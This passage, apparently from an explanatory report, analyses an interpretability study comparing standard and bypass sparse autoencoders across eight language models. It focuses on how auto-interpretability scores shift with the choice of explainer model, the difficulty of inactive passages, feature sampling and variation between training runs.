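With random inactive passages, the effect of bypass on each of the eight models has the same direction whichever model explains. Bypass helped the first five models and harmed Llama in both arrangements. The published 95% intervals for the first five all exclude zero. The changes for the two Gemma models are small, and three of their four intervals include zero.

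Harder inactive passages weaken the result. With Qwen as the explainer, all five gains remain, though most are smaller. With Mistral, the gains for GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7b disappear, and those for Pythia 160m and 6.9b shrink to 0.03 and 0.01. The researchers don't give intervals for this test, but those for random inactive passages are about ±0.04 or ±0.05. If the uncertainty is similar here, only the gain for Pythia 1.4b is clearly above zero with Mistral as the explainer. Llama's loss appears in all four columns and roughly doubles with the harder passages.

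#### A shift that only one SAE received

The GPT-2 results show why the gains depend so much on the explainer. With random inactive passages, the standard SAE's important features scored 0.47, slightly below chance, when Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral evaluated them, and 0.67 when the two models swapped roles. The bypass features scored 0.73 and 0.72, so the swap cut their lead from 0.26 to 0.05, almost entirely by raising the standard SAE's score.

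In the earlier formula, a and b were very different even though both SAEs went through the same pipeline each time, so using one pipeline throughout is not always enough. The important features of a standard SAE, many of which help reconstruct the dominant direction, seem to be an unusual group that one pair of models handles much better than the other.

Because the models swapped roles, the experiment can't show whether explaining or scoring was responsible. Mistral may have written better explanations of these features, or Qwen may have used poor ones more successfully. Having each model also score its own explanations would provide the two missing combinations, though a model might have an advantage with its own wording.

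#### Important features and random ones

The choice of features mattered even more than the explainer. On randomly sampled GPT-2 features, the standard and bypass SAEs scored 0.75 and 0.76 with Qwen as the explainer, and 0.71 and 0.72 with Mistral. On the most important features, the bypass SAE scored much higher than the standard one, at least when the inactive passages were random. A researcher who sampled features at random, as Paulo and colleagues and Puri and colleagues did for most of their comparisons, would miss this improvement.

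With random inactive passages, the random features' scores differed by about 0.03 or less between the two kinds of SAE in all eight models. For Pythia 1.4b, the standard SAE scored 0.02 higher with Qwen as the explainer, and the bypass SAE scored 0.02 higher with Mistral. Neither difference means much with only 100 features from each SAE, but a study that used a single explainer could rank one SAE above the other based on such a small difference.

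The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because the researchers scored only one trained SAE of each kind per model. Their results show that the important features of standard SAEs change greatly from one run to the next. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run. Scoring SAEs from several runs would show whether the important features still score low when training produces different ones.
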